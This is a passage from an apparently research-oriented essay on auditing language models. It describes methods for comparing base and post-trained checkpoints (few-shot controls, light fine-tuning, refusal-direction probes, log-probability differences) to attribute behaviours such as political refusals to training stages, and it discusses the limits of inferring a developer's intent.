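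An auditor testing for political refusals can reduce this problem by giving both checkpoints the same examples about cooking or travel, and running the test once with a refusal among the examples and once without. The difference in refusals between questions about China and questions about another country is then more informative than the total number of refusals, because there is no obvious reason for examples about cooking to affect the two sets of questions differently.

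Using the same prompt wording for both models also matters. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B to see why models agree with a user's mistaken opinion. Wording such as "I believe the answer is" was unsuitable because "I" has no settled referent in a base model, so the researchers removed the pronouns and reran the chat model with the new wording. The mechanism was already present in the base model. Post-training strengthened the parts that carry the user's opinion and left the parts that retrieve the answer almost unchanged.

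Light fine-tuning is a stronger remedy. The auditor trains the base on perhaps a thousand ordinary questions and answers, just enough for it to hold a conversation, and then runs the political test. The examples should leave out politics and refusals. The auditor should also be wary of answers written by another chat model, because the base could pick up that model's habits. As a control, the auditor can give an unrelated base the same training. If only the Qwen base then treats China differently, the new examples are unlikely to be the cause.

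Fine-tuning changes the checkpoint being examined. A positive result shows that a little harmless training is enough to bring the behaviour out, but not that the untouched base would ever have behaved that way. A negative result is also uncertain, because the new training may have covered up a weak tendency.

Activation probes avoid the need for an answer. To find a "refusal direction", a researcher can average a model's activations on harmful requests and subtract the average on harmless ones:

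$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

The auditor can then check how far the activations for a new prompt point in that direction. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to base and post-trained models, mainly from the Llama and Mistral families. The direction that separates true statements from false ones was much the same before and after post-training, but the refusal direction was different.

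A probe made from the chat model could therefore miss refusal in the base. It could also create refusal there. Du and colleagues found that the post-trained model's refusal direction works when transferred to the base, while the base's direction has little effect on the post-trained model. If an auditor pushes the base's activations along the chat model's direction and the base starts refusing, that shows only that the base can refuse, not that it was inclined to. A probe may also respond only to the subject of a question. Almost any model can tell a question about Tiananmen from one about cake, whether or not it is disposed to censor.

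Another option is to compare how probable fixed replies are, so that the base doesn't have to write one. Kou and colleagues did this for two replies that differed only in the variety of English. Applied to refusals, their approach would work as follows. Let $\Delta(y \mid x)$ be the change from base to chat model in the log-probability per token of reply $y$ to request $x$. The auditor writes a refusal $r$ and a helpful answer $a$ for each request and calculates

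$$\left[\Delta(r \mid \text{China}) - \Delta(a \mid \text{China})\right] - \left[\Delta(r \mid \text{foreign}) - \Delta(a \mid \text{foreign})\right]$$

A positive result means that post-training favoured refusal more when the request was about China. A general increase in refusals cancels out.

The method can detect a change that is not visible in the outputs. In the ten lineages, post-training made replies more standard for everyone, yet preference optimisation favoured matching a user's British or Australian spelling over matching African American English or Singlish. The method can also mislead. In OLMo-2-32B, training had raised the probability of unlikely replies in general, and the result was reversed until the researchers adjusted for this.

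### When two stages are both responsible

All these remedies assume that the behaviour belongs to one stage, but one stage may plant a disposition that only a later stage exposes. Suppose a developer's mid-training data contains refusals to discuss Chinese politics, and that the developer then fine-tunes the model on harmless conversations. Here are hypothetical gaps between the refusal rates for China and for a foreign country, with and without those refusals in the data:

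| Mid-training data | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Without the refusals | 1 point | 2 points |
| With the refusals | 2 points | 45 points |

An outsider would normally have only the two checkpoints trained with the refusals, and would see the gap grow from 2 points to 45 during fine-tuning. The fine-tuning examples alone don't explain that growth, since they add just 1 point when the earlier refusals are missing. Removing the examples would not remove the disposition, because almost any other conversational training might expose it.

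To complete the table, the auditor needs a second base model trained without the suspect data. ByteDance makes this possible for synthetic instruction data by publishing two Seed-OSS base models, one trained with that data and one without it.

Experiments confirm that earlier training can determine the effect of a later stage. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen models either to show a target behaviour more often or to suppress it, then applied the same reinforcement learning. Qwen2-7B then showed the behaviour more than 98% of the time if it had been fine-tuned to show it more often or had received no fine-tuning. It never acquired the behaviour if it had been fine-tuned to suppress it.

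In a mathematics experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the behaviour appeared 3.9% of the time at the start and 26.6% after fine-tuning that encouraged it. Reinforcement learning with frequent ("dense") rewards raised the rate above 85% in both the original and fine-tuned versions. With infrequent ("sparse") rewards, only the fine-tuned version acquired the behaviour. An auditor comparing that version's checkpoints before and after the sparse-reward training would see a large rise and credit it to the rewards, although the same rewards did not produce the behaviour without the earlier fine-tuning.

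Later stages can also hide part of an earlier change. Liu and colleagues followed Nemotron-Cascade through seven training stages and found that a late round of reinforcement learning for instruction following made the model more cooperative again. But when the model could see a longer history, its cooperation still fell more than the base model's did. An auditor who checked only the average level of cooperation might have concluded that this round had undone the earlier change.

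It is safer to conclude that a behaviour became visible between the base and SFT checkpoints in a particular test than that fine-tuning inserted it. The first conclusion holds even if the base already had the disposition, the base did not understand the prompt, or both stages were necessary. To support the second, an auditor would need to show that the same fine-tuning produces the behaviour in a base that lacks the disposition, and that other fine-tuning does not produce it in the original base. If the baseline is outdated, as K2-Base is for K2.5, even the safer conclusion covers an interval that includes trillions of tokens of further pre-training.

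### Cause and intent

Even firm evidence that a training stage caused a behaviour would not show whether anyone intended it. DeepSeek trained DeepSeekMath-RL to solve mathematics problems, but the model's contributions in the public goods game were 32 points lower than the SFT checkpoint's. DeepSeek had no obvious reason to want that, so the drop was most likely a side effect, perhaps because the training encouraged the model to calculate which choice earns the most in each round.

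Comparing checkpoints reveals no more about the cause of political behaviour than about the cause of any other behaviour, though political behaviour is more open to suspicion because a developer could have a motive. Bladon and Bent say they can't tell from their data whether a preference for a country is deliberate or a side effect of training for helpfulness or caution. Qwen's shift could have come from instructions to the people who wrote its training examples, from those people's own assumptions, or from answers copied from another model, and any of these could produce the same pair of checkpoints.

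Researchers can overstate the evidence for intent even when they know its limits. Haselhorst and colleagues write in an appendix that their result gives high confidence in a "structured, deliberately installed behavior", but a few sentences later they say they stop short of asserting deliberate installation. Their evidence supports only the more cautious statement. To tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or accidental, an outside auditor would need records they don't have, such as the instructions given to annotators, the reward rules and the developer's internal discussions of them.
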